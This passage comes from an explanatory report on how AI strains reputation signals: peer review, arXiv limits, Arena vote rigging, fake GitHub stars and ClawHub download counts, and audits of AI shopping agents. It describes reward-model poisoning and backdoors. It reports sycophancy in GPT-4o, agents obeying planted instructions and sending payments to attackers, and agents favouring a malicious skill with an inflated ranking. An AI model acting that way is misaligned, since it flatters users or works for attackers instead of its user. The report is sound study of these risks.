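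The best evidence on AI-written referee reports comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference whose reports are public. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examines all 75,800 reports on the 19,490 papers under review for 2026. Pangram, the AI-detection company behind the Amazon figures above, had labelled 15,899 of the reports (21%) as AI-generated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) adds that AI edited or partly wrote a further 39%. ICLR prohibited reviewers from generating reports with AI, and the senior researchers overseeing the reviewers could see their names, so reviewers had reasons both to write well and to hide any AI use.

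*Stop Automating Peer Review* also includes its own validation of Pangram's labels. The growth of the practice is harder to measure. *Gen-Review* (2025) cites an estimate that AI may have assisted with 15% of the reports for ICLR 2024. The estimate comes from GPTZero's detector and covers assistance as well as full generation, so comparing it with the 21% would probably understate the growth.

ICLR papers receive about four reports each. If the AI-generated ones were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reports would have at least one, and 20% would have two or more:

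1 − 0.79<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.61

1 − 0.79<sup>4</sup> − 4(0.21)(0.79<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 0.20.

Papers with two or more AI-written reviews are a particular worry, since part of the value of having several referees is that their views differ. *Stop Automating Peer Review* had AI agents review 60 of the ICLR papers and found that their reviews lacked the range of perspectives in human ones. An editor who receives two favourable reports from similar models may mistake them for independent agreement. The second report adds little to the first, so the effect resembles a mild, unintended Sybil attack.

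An AI-written referee report may be accurate, and some human reports are careless. But an AI-written report can't show that an expert has read the paper, which is much of what a report is for. An editor can partly make up for this by checking the objections, since a mistake in a proof is real no matter who found it. Praise is harder to check, so its value depends more on who wrote it.

### Does polished writing still predict good research?

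Referees and readers have also used the quality of a paper's writing as a rough guide to how much care went into it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this guide still works. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024, and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify preprints probably written with a language model. They then compared the change in authors' output after their first such paper with the change for similar authors who had none. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The largest gains, of up to 89%, were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are more likely to be writing in a second language.

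For writing, they used the Flesch Reading Ease score,

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

with its sign reversed so that a higher number means more complex prose. Their measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers written without AI, more complex prose went with a better chance of publication. Among AI-assisted papers it went with a worse one. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024.

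This is good evidence that sophisticated prose is no longer a reassuring sign in AI-assisted papers, but weaker evidence that the research in them is worse. The Flesch score measures complexity by the length of words and sentences, which is only part of what people mean by polish. Both measures of quality also depend on referees, who may have marked papers down because the prose sounded like ChatGPT. Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish cause and effect and their detector misses heavily edited AI text. Their data also end before reasoning models and AI research assistants arrived, which can do far more of the work than just the writing.

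The consequences may resemble those on Freelancer.com, where employers gave more weight to reputation once cover letters became easy to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' names and institutions. That would hurt the researchers who gained most from help with their English.

Evidence conflicts on whether AI also concentrates citations on famous work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers adopted language models, the papers they cited were slightly newer and no more heavily cited than before. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a test in which about 90% of the real papers GPT-4o suggested were among the 10% most cited in their fields. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that papers with invented references cited more prominent authors even in their genuine references. The findings may differ because of how people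 use the tools. A model that searches can find obscure work, while one answering from memory tends to name papers that are already widely cited. In the latter case, citation counts would increasingly reflect earlier fame.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

Easier writing also means more papers to check. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026) announced the limits for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calling them a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Papers used to take long enough to write that moderators had to restrain only a few unusually prolific people. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in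 September 2026. That month's submissions brought almost 9,000 support tickets.

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the work meets its standards. Its complaint is about narrow papers with little in them, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors sends in many of the poor papers, and that good ones can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for submitting AI slop.

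arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. Submissions might have risen faster without the limit, and the total doesn't show whether moderators now spend less time on bad papers, which was the limit's purpose.

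Avasthi (2026), who supports preprints and wrote the criticism with help from Claude, argues that the limit restricts the wrong people. It counts only the person who submits a paper, not the co-authors, so a paper mill can avoid it by rotating submitters. But it affects a laboratory that finishes three papers at once, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone facing a conference deadline. Rejected papers count too, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an honest author's monthly allowance. Avasthi would rather have software check whether papers match their data and code, and speed up those with a full trail of evidence.

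The limit still allows 24 papers a year, more than most honest researchers write, and a large laboratory can rotate submitters just as a paper mill can. For many prolific authors, then, the limit mostly delays papers. It is a greater burden on people who work alone, especially those who use AI to do sound research quickly. The limit works only if arXiv can stop one person from using several accounts, which makes the endorsement rule more important than it looks.

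### References are easier to check than opinions

Citations are easier to check than customer reviews because an editor can look up whether a cited paper exists. Xu and colleagues used software to check 2.2 million references, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid. More than two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, so a journal that automatically rejected flagged papers would wrong many honest authors. But there was only about one flag for every 22 papers, so an editor could ask the author for a copy of the doubtful source.

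Checking that references exist can miss false ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing-education conference, up from 3 the year before. One reference elsewhere in its sample gave a real title and venue but got every author wrong, and software that looks up only titles would accept it. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of non-existent papers have their own entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so looking up a false reference can seem to confirm it. They think it is more common for papers to cite real work for claims it doesn't make, and no reliable tool yet detects this.

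AI can also help referees check the research itself. Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers that human referees had already passed. It looked for objective mistakes, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Experts examined 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%), most of them minor.

Authors will be able to run the same tools before they submit. A careless author can then remove the invented references without reading any of the real ones, and editors will lose a useful warning sign. Correcting a wrong formula, however, improves the paper regardless of who does it or why.

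## Can votes, stars and download counts still rank AI systems?

A chatbot's ranking is harder to check than the existence of a cited paper, because there is no record to look up that shows which chatbot is best. The best-known ranking based on users' votes is Arena, which began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its rankings influence which models people use and which companies get publicity and funding, so there is a lot to gain from cheating.

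### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena gives each model a score, *R*. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>j</sub> − *R*<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>).

Two models with the same score each win half the time. A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of votes, and one 400 points ahead 91%. Chess uses the same formula for its Elo ratings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena at first adjusted scores after every vote. It now uses a statistical model called Bradley–Terry to find the scores that best fit all the votes at once.

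Suppose a model has 3,000 votes and is level with its rivals, so it has won 1,500 of them. To gain 10 points, it must raise its share of wins from 50% to 51.4%. If a cheat adds *x* fake wins, then

(1,500 + *x*) / (3,000 + *x*) = 0.5144,

which gives *x* ≈ 90. The number grows in proportion to the votes a model already has. A new model with 1,000 votes, the fewest that Arena accepts before listing one, would need only about 30 fake wins, while a model with 30,000 would need about 900.

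This example assumes that all the rivals have the same fixed score, that there are no ties, that the cheat always recognises the model, and that Arena counts every fake vote. A 10-point gain is smaller than the margin of error after 3,000 votes, about 12 points either way, but it could still change a model's rank where several models have nearly the same score.

Cheats also can't choose which models they see. With 190 models on the site, each equally likely to appear, a given model is in about 1% of contests, so giving it 90 fake wins would take more than 8,000 contests.

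### The cost of rigging the vote

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers and tested attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from 1.7 million real votes. They could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 fake votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, spread over 206,000 contests.

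Without defences, the attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for the software that recognises the model. Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it began adding logins and further checks after Huang and colleagues reported the problem. They estimate that if Arena ignored votes on repeated questions, an attacker would have to pay about $2.20 per contest, or roughly $450,000 to move a model from fifth to first. This defence is weaker against a company promoting its own model, because it can recognise its own output more easily. Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts.

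Min and colleagues found a more efficient way to cheat. Arena calculates all the models' scores together, so an attacker can also shift one model's score by voting on two others. In their simulations, a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several vote-rigging strategies on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes moved some models up as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the total. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so a small gain there might take up to 100,000 fake ones. Its coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the experiment's and are probably much easier to rig.

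Fleisig and colleagues also raised models by up to 15 places without any dishonest votes. They added more contests on questions that suited the model, for instance in a language it handled unusually well. Bot detection and logins can't stop this, because the voter may be a real person giving an honest opinion. A fairer method would give each type of question equal weight, though someone would have to decide what the types are.

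Adding copies of models that the favoured model usually beats also raised it by up to 15 places, and the two methods together raised one model by 45. Arena's scoring shares this weakness with the Borda count, a voting system that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and political scientists have documented people there putting up extra candidates to help a favourite. The tactic seems to work less well in Nauru, which gives much less weight to lower rankings. With a similar change to Arena's scoring, the largest gain from extra copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on the live site.

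### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

AI companies can gain an advantage from Arena's rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. A company could test many versions, release the one that scored best, and keep the other scores secret. Because every score is partly luck, the highest of 27 scores will usually overstate how good that version is.

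In its reply, Arena put this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. The estimate is plausible, because if 50 identical models each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would put the best one about 14 points too high. Eleven points is a modest advantage, but it is about as much as 100 fake wins would add in the example above.

Private versions differ, though, so a company that picks the one voters like best keeps that advantage after the luck evens out. Arena sees this as a benefit, since it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues think it teaches companies to please Arena's voters without making better models. The Llama 4 case supports their view. Meta entered an experimental version customised to appeal to people, but released a different one. Arena said in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon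 Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to the site.

Surge AI, which sells human-rated training data, says the customised model answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. It also rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected by chance. But many of the paired answers may have been close in quality, and Surge AI gains if people distrust free votes.

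Some of the dispute was about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of Arena's data, while Arena put the share for open models at 40.9%. Arena's figure includes models that anyone can download but whose makers don't fully disclose how they were built. Singh and colleagues estimated that those models received another 29.7%, which brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Singh and colleagues also showed that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate on a separate test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Both sides have a stake in the argument: several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena is now a business with revenue of about $100 million a year.

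Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it now labels a score from private testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had quietly disappeared, while the official list named only 47. But companies may still test several versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares their scores only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit companies to, say, three versions at a time.

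Arena also relies less on votes than it used to. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a correction in May 2026 for some voters' tendency to prefer whichever answer is on the left. In June, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents based on what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. In October, it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions. These measures have problems too. Until 12 October, one gave agents credit for recovering from mistakes in running commands but none for avoiding them. A cheat would have to fake a whole working session to influence these measures, which takes more effort than faking a vote, though an AI agent could probably do it.

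### Fake stars on GitHub

Developers often look for AI software on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where users can star a project to show approval or bookmark it. Sellers offer these stars in bulk. In July 2024, the lowest price was ten cents per star.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs of bought stars. The study's software looked for accounts that starred one project and did almost nothing else. It also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts that had starred the same ten or more projects, with at least half of the group starring each project within a 30-day period. Sellers can disguise their accounts, but they still have to deliver the stars on time, which leaves a pattern.

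The search found 6.0 million suspect stars. Some had gone to popular projects that had probably not paid for them. Sellers may have starred these projects to make their accounts look normal. Hao He and colleagues therefore kept only projects that had received more than 50 suspect stars in a single month. Suspect stars also had to make up most of that month's stars and over a tenth of the project's total. That left 3.81 million suspect stars, given to 18,617 projects by about 301,000 accounts.

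The researchers can't say how many of the flagged projects are false alarms, but they have good indirect evidence that the detection works. About 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. The software also found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign. The problem grew quickly in 2024, and in July one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had apparently bought some.

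Many of the deleted projects were named as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise, although they could no longer inspect the contents. One project they did inspect stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. At least 109 of its 111 stars were suspect, and those would have cost about $11 at the lowest price. Of the roughly 580 surviving projects they read, 23% were spam or malware, and the next largest group, at 17%, was AI projects. Many of these were start-ups' products or code for academic papers.

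Bought stars do little for a project's long-term popularity. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more genuine ones the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and then slightly fewer. A 1% increase in genuine stars was followed by 0.36% more the next month. These are correlations, and people who buy stars may have weaker projects. Even a short-lived effect may be enough to help spread malware, since 84% of the suspect projects were active for less than ten days. GitHub seems to have limited the damage. Only 78 of the projects appeared in the available records of its trending page, and few of the projects published as ready-made packages had many users.

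Generative AI probably had little to do with this, since faking stars has only ever required accounts, not text that a language model could write.

### Download counts for agents' tools

Download counts can be even easier to fake than stars, because a site may not check who is downloading. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people extend with "skills", add-on packages of instructions and code, many of which come from a marketplace called ClawHub. Early in 2026 a security researcher named O'Reilly published a harmless test skill there with a hidden back door. O'Reilly told The Stack that the site didn't detect repeated downloads by the same person. The skill's count rose to more than 4,000, making it the most downloaded on the site.

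The security company Silverfort did much the same in March. Its *Hijacking trust* explains that ClawHub ranked skills with more downloads higher in its search results. The company published a skill that claimed to connect to Outlook, Microsoft's email service, but also sent back users' names and the domain names of their networks. Silverfort then faked enough downloads to move the skill to the top of its category. Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, according to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*. The number of victims may be much lower, because one user can run a skill many times.

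AI agents made some of those choices without a person looking at the rankings. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*, a summary of Silverfort's work, says that agents told to find the best tool for a task consulted ClawHub's rankings and favoured the skill because of its inflated count. A person might have wondered why such a popular skill had appeared only that week.

ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report, according to Rankiteo. The fix makes a skill's count harder to inflate, but a high count still doesn't mean that the skill is safe. ClawHub had also begun scanning skills for malware after earlier attacks, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Two of them stole information from Mac computers. ClawHub removed all five when Unit 42 reported them.

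### When sincere ratings mislead

A thumbs-up can influence an AI system more directly than a star, because developers also use ratings in training. They often use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and then use it to score the chatbot's answers. One user's rating can therefore affect the answers the chatbot later gives to people who have never rated anything.

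Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI tested its changes one at a time, and each looked beneficial. None of its pre-launch checks tested for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

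A diner who gets food poisoning usually knows something went wrong, but someone whose bad idea ChatGPT has praised may give a thumbs-up and regret it a month later, when they can no longer rate the response. More ratings would not fix this, because they would contain the same error. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user ratings are good. In effect, this gave its expert testers more power to overrule user ratings.

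### Poisoned feedback

Someone could also rate answers dishonestly to change a model, and this has worked in experiments. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), researchers corrupted some of the human preferences used to train a reward model, so that it would favour harmful answers whenever a secret word appeared in the question. With 0.5% of the data corrupted, the reward model's accuracy on questions containing the word fell from 73% to between 42% and 54%, depending on how the researchers chose the examples to corrupt. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 74%, so a developer running normal tests would not have noticed the problem. A finished chatbot may be harder to corrupt than the reward model.

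*Best-of-Venom* (2024) used poisoned preference data to make models mention chosen names favourably, which is close to what an advertiser might want. Making them speak badly of a name was generally harder. *PoisonBench* (2024) found that small amounts of poisoned data could change a model's behaviour, and that some training methods resisted the poisoning better than others.

All three experiments assume that the attacker can add examples to the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) instead considers an ordinary user who can only ask questions and rate the answers. It describes how, if the developer trains on those ratings, such a user could make the model more likely to give everyone else a false answer that the user has chosen.

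These experiments don't show that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot, and developers can discard ratings from suspicious accounts or give them little weight. But having many users protects a chatbot less on subjects that few people ask about. Corrupting 0.5% of all the ratings that a popular chatbot receives would take a huge number of accounts, but a handful could supply most of the ratings for answers about a particular small company or an obscure medicine, much as 30 fake wins can move a new model on Arena.

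## How strongly do popularity claims sway AI shopping agents?

Silverfort's fake downloads swayed AI agents on ClawHub, but one case isn't enough to measure how strongly such a signal affects an agent's choices. Researchers measure this by showing a model two nearly identical products, adding a claim to one of them, and recording which one the model picks. They also swap which product carries the claim and which comes first, so that neither the product nor its position can explain the result.

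### Putting a price on a claim

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used this method to work out what a claim is worth in money. They wrote 12 pairs of product descriptions, six for headphones and six for coffee machines. The two products in each pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one description had an extra sentence such as "A popular choice." The model, acting as a shopping assistant, had to recommend one product by answering only "Left" or "Right".

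The researchers then raised the price of the product with the claim in steps, up to 26% above the other product's price. The claim's "price-equivalent" is the premium at which the model picks that product half the time. The claim sways the model as much as a discount of that size would, but the buyer still pays the full price. The main audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials.

The fullest results are for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and the researchers tested in July 2026.

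| Sentence added to one product | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio or coffee experts | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Has a printed serial number | 2.0% | 1.5% |

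On a $130 pair of headphones, the 10,000-customer claim was worth about $17. That claim also called the product a best-seller, so the number alone doesn't explain why it had more effect than the 1,000-customer claim. It was still worth 10.6% when the rival product carried a dull sentence of similar length, so most of the effect came from its content. Relevance also mattered, since a recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

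These percentages are rough. The value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% depending on how the request was worded, and from 10% to more than 26% across individual pairs of headphones. The model had to answer in one word and couldn't look anything up, so a working shopping agent may behave differently.

### Why counting choices isn't enough

At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the headphones with the 10,000-customer claim in all 144 trials. When the added sentence instead mentioned a printed serial number, it picked those headphones 99% of the time. Almost any extra detail can break the tie between otherwise identical products, and with both rates so close to the maximum, they can't show whether one sentence is much more persuasive than the other. Raising the price of the headphones with the added sentence shows how soon the model stops choosing them.

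Counting how often an agent picks a product can misrank how strongly different claims sway it. GPT-4o picked the product with "only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but stopped choosing it when it cost 1.6% more. It preferred "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72% of the time, but held that preference even when the product cost up to 22.3% more.

Price-equivalents are harder to compare between models, because they also depend on how much each model cares about price. Suppose a claim has a pull of *a*, and each percentage point of extra price pushes the model away by *s*. The model is evenly split when the two cancel out, at a premium of

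*g* = *a* / *s*.

If *a* is 2 and *s* is 0.2, the claim is worth 10%. For a model half as sensitive to price, the same claim would be worth 20%, even though its effect on the model's choices was no stronger. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also offered each model two products with no claim on either, identical except that one cost 10% more, and recorded how often it chose the more expensive one.

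| Model | Released | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Audio experts | Chose the dearer of two identical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | December 2024 | Over 110% | Over 110% | 1.9% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 18% |
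| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Jev | September 2026 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

The problem is clearest in Amazon's Nova Micro, which kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price but barely reacted to price even without a claim. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of the claim's strength. The seventh model in the main audit, Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024, picked the first product about 97% of the time, so it has no meaningful price-equivalent. Jev, a TypeSafe AI model tested separately, returns a choice with probabilities instead of writing text.

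GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both nearly always avoided the more expensive of two identical products, so the gap between 12.9% and 1.8% probably reflects a real difference in how they respond to the best-seller claim. But Claude's 1.8% comes from averaging its choices over six very different pairs of products. In some pairs Claude dropped the best-seller as soon as its price rose, and in others it chose the best-seller even when it cost 26% more. The median price-equivalent across the pairs was 10%. A seller of the right product could therefore gain a good deal from the claim even with Claude.

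Jev's figures are also unstable. When Jev received the same product details as structured data instead of ordinary text, the value of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. The two models from 2026 gave less weight to that claim than the older models did, but two models are too few to show a trend. Both responded more strongly to the claim of 100,000 customers.

### Ratings and badges in a shop

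Real shops offer more than two products, and the products differ. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop page with eight products taken from Amazon. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Three models from 2025 chose what to buy. The table shows how each change would affect how often a model picks a product that it would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

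| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The models were slightly less likely to choose advertised products and much more likely to choose products the shop endorsed. Their response to ratings is more worrying, because a tenth of a star is cheap to fake. A product with 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars needs only 25 more five-star reviews to reach 4.6. With GPT-4.1, the higher rating could double the product's share of sales from 10% to 20%, and the larger number of reviews would increase it slightly more.

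Allouah and colleagues also estimated that the badge would let a seller raise the price by 92% with Claude, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini without losing sales. These increases are far larger than any that a claim supported with GPT-4o in the headphone test. The results don't conflict, because price matters more between two identical pairs of headphones than between eight different products, so a claim offsets a smaller price difference. The larger figures are also extrapolated by a statistical model from fairly modest price changes, so 138% shouldn't be taken literally.

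Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared agents with people. Their system, ABxLab, alters a shop's web pages before an agent reads them. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, three released in 2024 and the rest in 2025. In each trial, an agent compared two product pages and put one product in its basket. ABxLab added a line to some pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from Wirecutter, a product-review site.

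Most models picked the higher-rated product much more often, even though the two products' ratings never differed by more than 10 points out of 100. A higher rating raised a product's chance of being picked by 34 percentage points with GPT-4o, 62 with GPT-5 and 81 with o4-mini. Among 30 people given the same choices, the increase was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size.

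The added lines had the most effect when products had the same price and rating. In that case, they raised GPT-5's chance of picking a product by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 13 points when prices and ratings differed. The average for people, measured only with the original prices and ratings, was 10 points. These averages cover ten different lines, including free shipping and two-for-one offers. Wirecutter's recommendation had the largest effect, followed by the two-for-one offer and then the best-seller claim.

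Not every model followed this pattern. The added lines made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 Nano, but it was still a poor shopper because it nearly always took whichever product it saw first.

### False claims in a simulated market

None of these experiments tested whether agents would fall for a lie while carrying out a whole purchase. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) came closer by building a market run entirely by AI agents. In its larger version, 100 customer agents deal with 300 business agents that sell Mexican food or home repairs. Each customer agent has to find everything its customer wants at the lowest price. It searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays.

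The researchers planted two kinds of text in the businesses' descriptions. One was ordinary false advertising, such as invented restaurant awards, a made-up customer quote or a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers. The other was prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the AI. For example, one injection instructed customer agents to choose a particular restaurant regardless of other factors. An agent that obeys such a command is no longer working for its user, which is a different failure from misjudging the evidence by believing a false award.

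| Model | Released | Invented awards and popularity | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Resisted | Resisted |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Mostly resisted | Mostly resisted |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | Mostly resisted | Some losses to the most aggressive version |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Accounts differ | Often sent every payment to the attacker |
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | Paid the manipulators more | Often sent every payment to the attacker |
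| Qwen3-4B | July 2025 | Paid the manipulators more | Often sent every payment to the attacker |

Bansal and colleagues list GPT-4o among the models that false advertising swayed, but Microsoft's blog post on the research, *Magentic Marketplace*, lists only the two smaller models.

GPT-4.1 mostly resisted false popularity claims here, but in the ABxLab test the added lines raised its chance of picking a product by 57 points when prices and ratings were equal. Popularity claims probably matter more to an agent choosing between equivalent products, which has little else to go on, than to one that needs empanadas and outdoor seating at the lowest price. A model that resists these claims in one task may therefore be easy to sway when its user has asked only for "a good pair of headphones".

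Agents in this market also favored the first offer they received, which distorted their choices more than popularity did. Agents that completed purchases accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, so a dishonest restaurant might gain more by replying quickly than by inventing awards.

Microsoft's researchers followed this up in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), using 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange bargaining tactics. A buyer agent tried them on a seller agent whose coffee beans were worth $4 each. In one, the buyer cited an imaginary "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2. The seller made a loss in 0.2% of negotiations when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% on GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B.

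The models resisted familiar tactics, including ordinary appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues suspect that training taught them to recognise those tactics but not stranger ones. If so, a model may ignore a fake restaurant award only because it was trained on many similar claims, and an unusual, unverified claim could still sway it.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested bargaining by newer models acting as buyers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025. The models closed nearly every deal, but usually near the worst price their user could have accepted. The benchmark did not test popularity claims. Of the studies described here, only the price-equivalent audit tested those claims on models released in 2026.

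### Is it a mistake to believe a popularity claim?

If 10,000 people really chose one pair of headphones, a sensible shopper with no other way to decide should probably choose it too. Buecheler and colleagues treated every claim in their audit as true, and they don't say that a high price-equivalent proves a model is irrational. A strong response to expert advice may also be reasonable, especially in models that mostly ignore experts in the wrong field.

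This defence works fairly well for popularity claims, as long as they are true. It doesn't justify GPT-4o paying up to 22.3% more for a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", because the two statements contain the same information.

The agents are vulnerable because they gave weight to a claim that the seller could have made up. Suppose a true claim of 10,000 customers justifies paying $17 more, and a false one provides no information about the product. If only one such claim in four is true, an agent that can't tell the true ones from the false ones should pay about $4 more. An agent that still pays $17 more gives every seller a reason to add the claim, which makes it even less reliable. Sellers can add it with almost no effort, so it can't separate honest sellers from dishonest ones unless someone checks it or punishes lies.

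The product details in the audit also gave some reason to doubt the popularity claim, because both products in a pair had the same number of ratings. That would be a little surprising if one had far outsold the other. It doesn't disprove the claim, but a careful shopper might have wanted more evidence before paying a fifth more.

Users can make agents less credulous by telling them what to value. In a test on six models, Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, and those recommendations then had almost no effect. When told that the user valued them highly, the agents followed them almost every time. However, an agent told to distrust experts will also ignore good advice.

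The agent would do better to check the claim against something the seller doesn't control, such as the shop's sales records. A web search is a weaker check because the seller can plant false pages. None of these experiments gave agents independent sales records, so they don't show whether an agent would consult them before believing the seller.

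## What happens when planted pages reach AI assistants?

Some sellers pay specialist companies to plant pages where an assistant's web search will find them.

### From a web page to a recommendation

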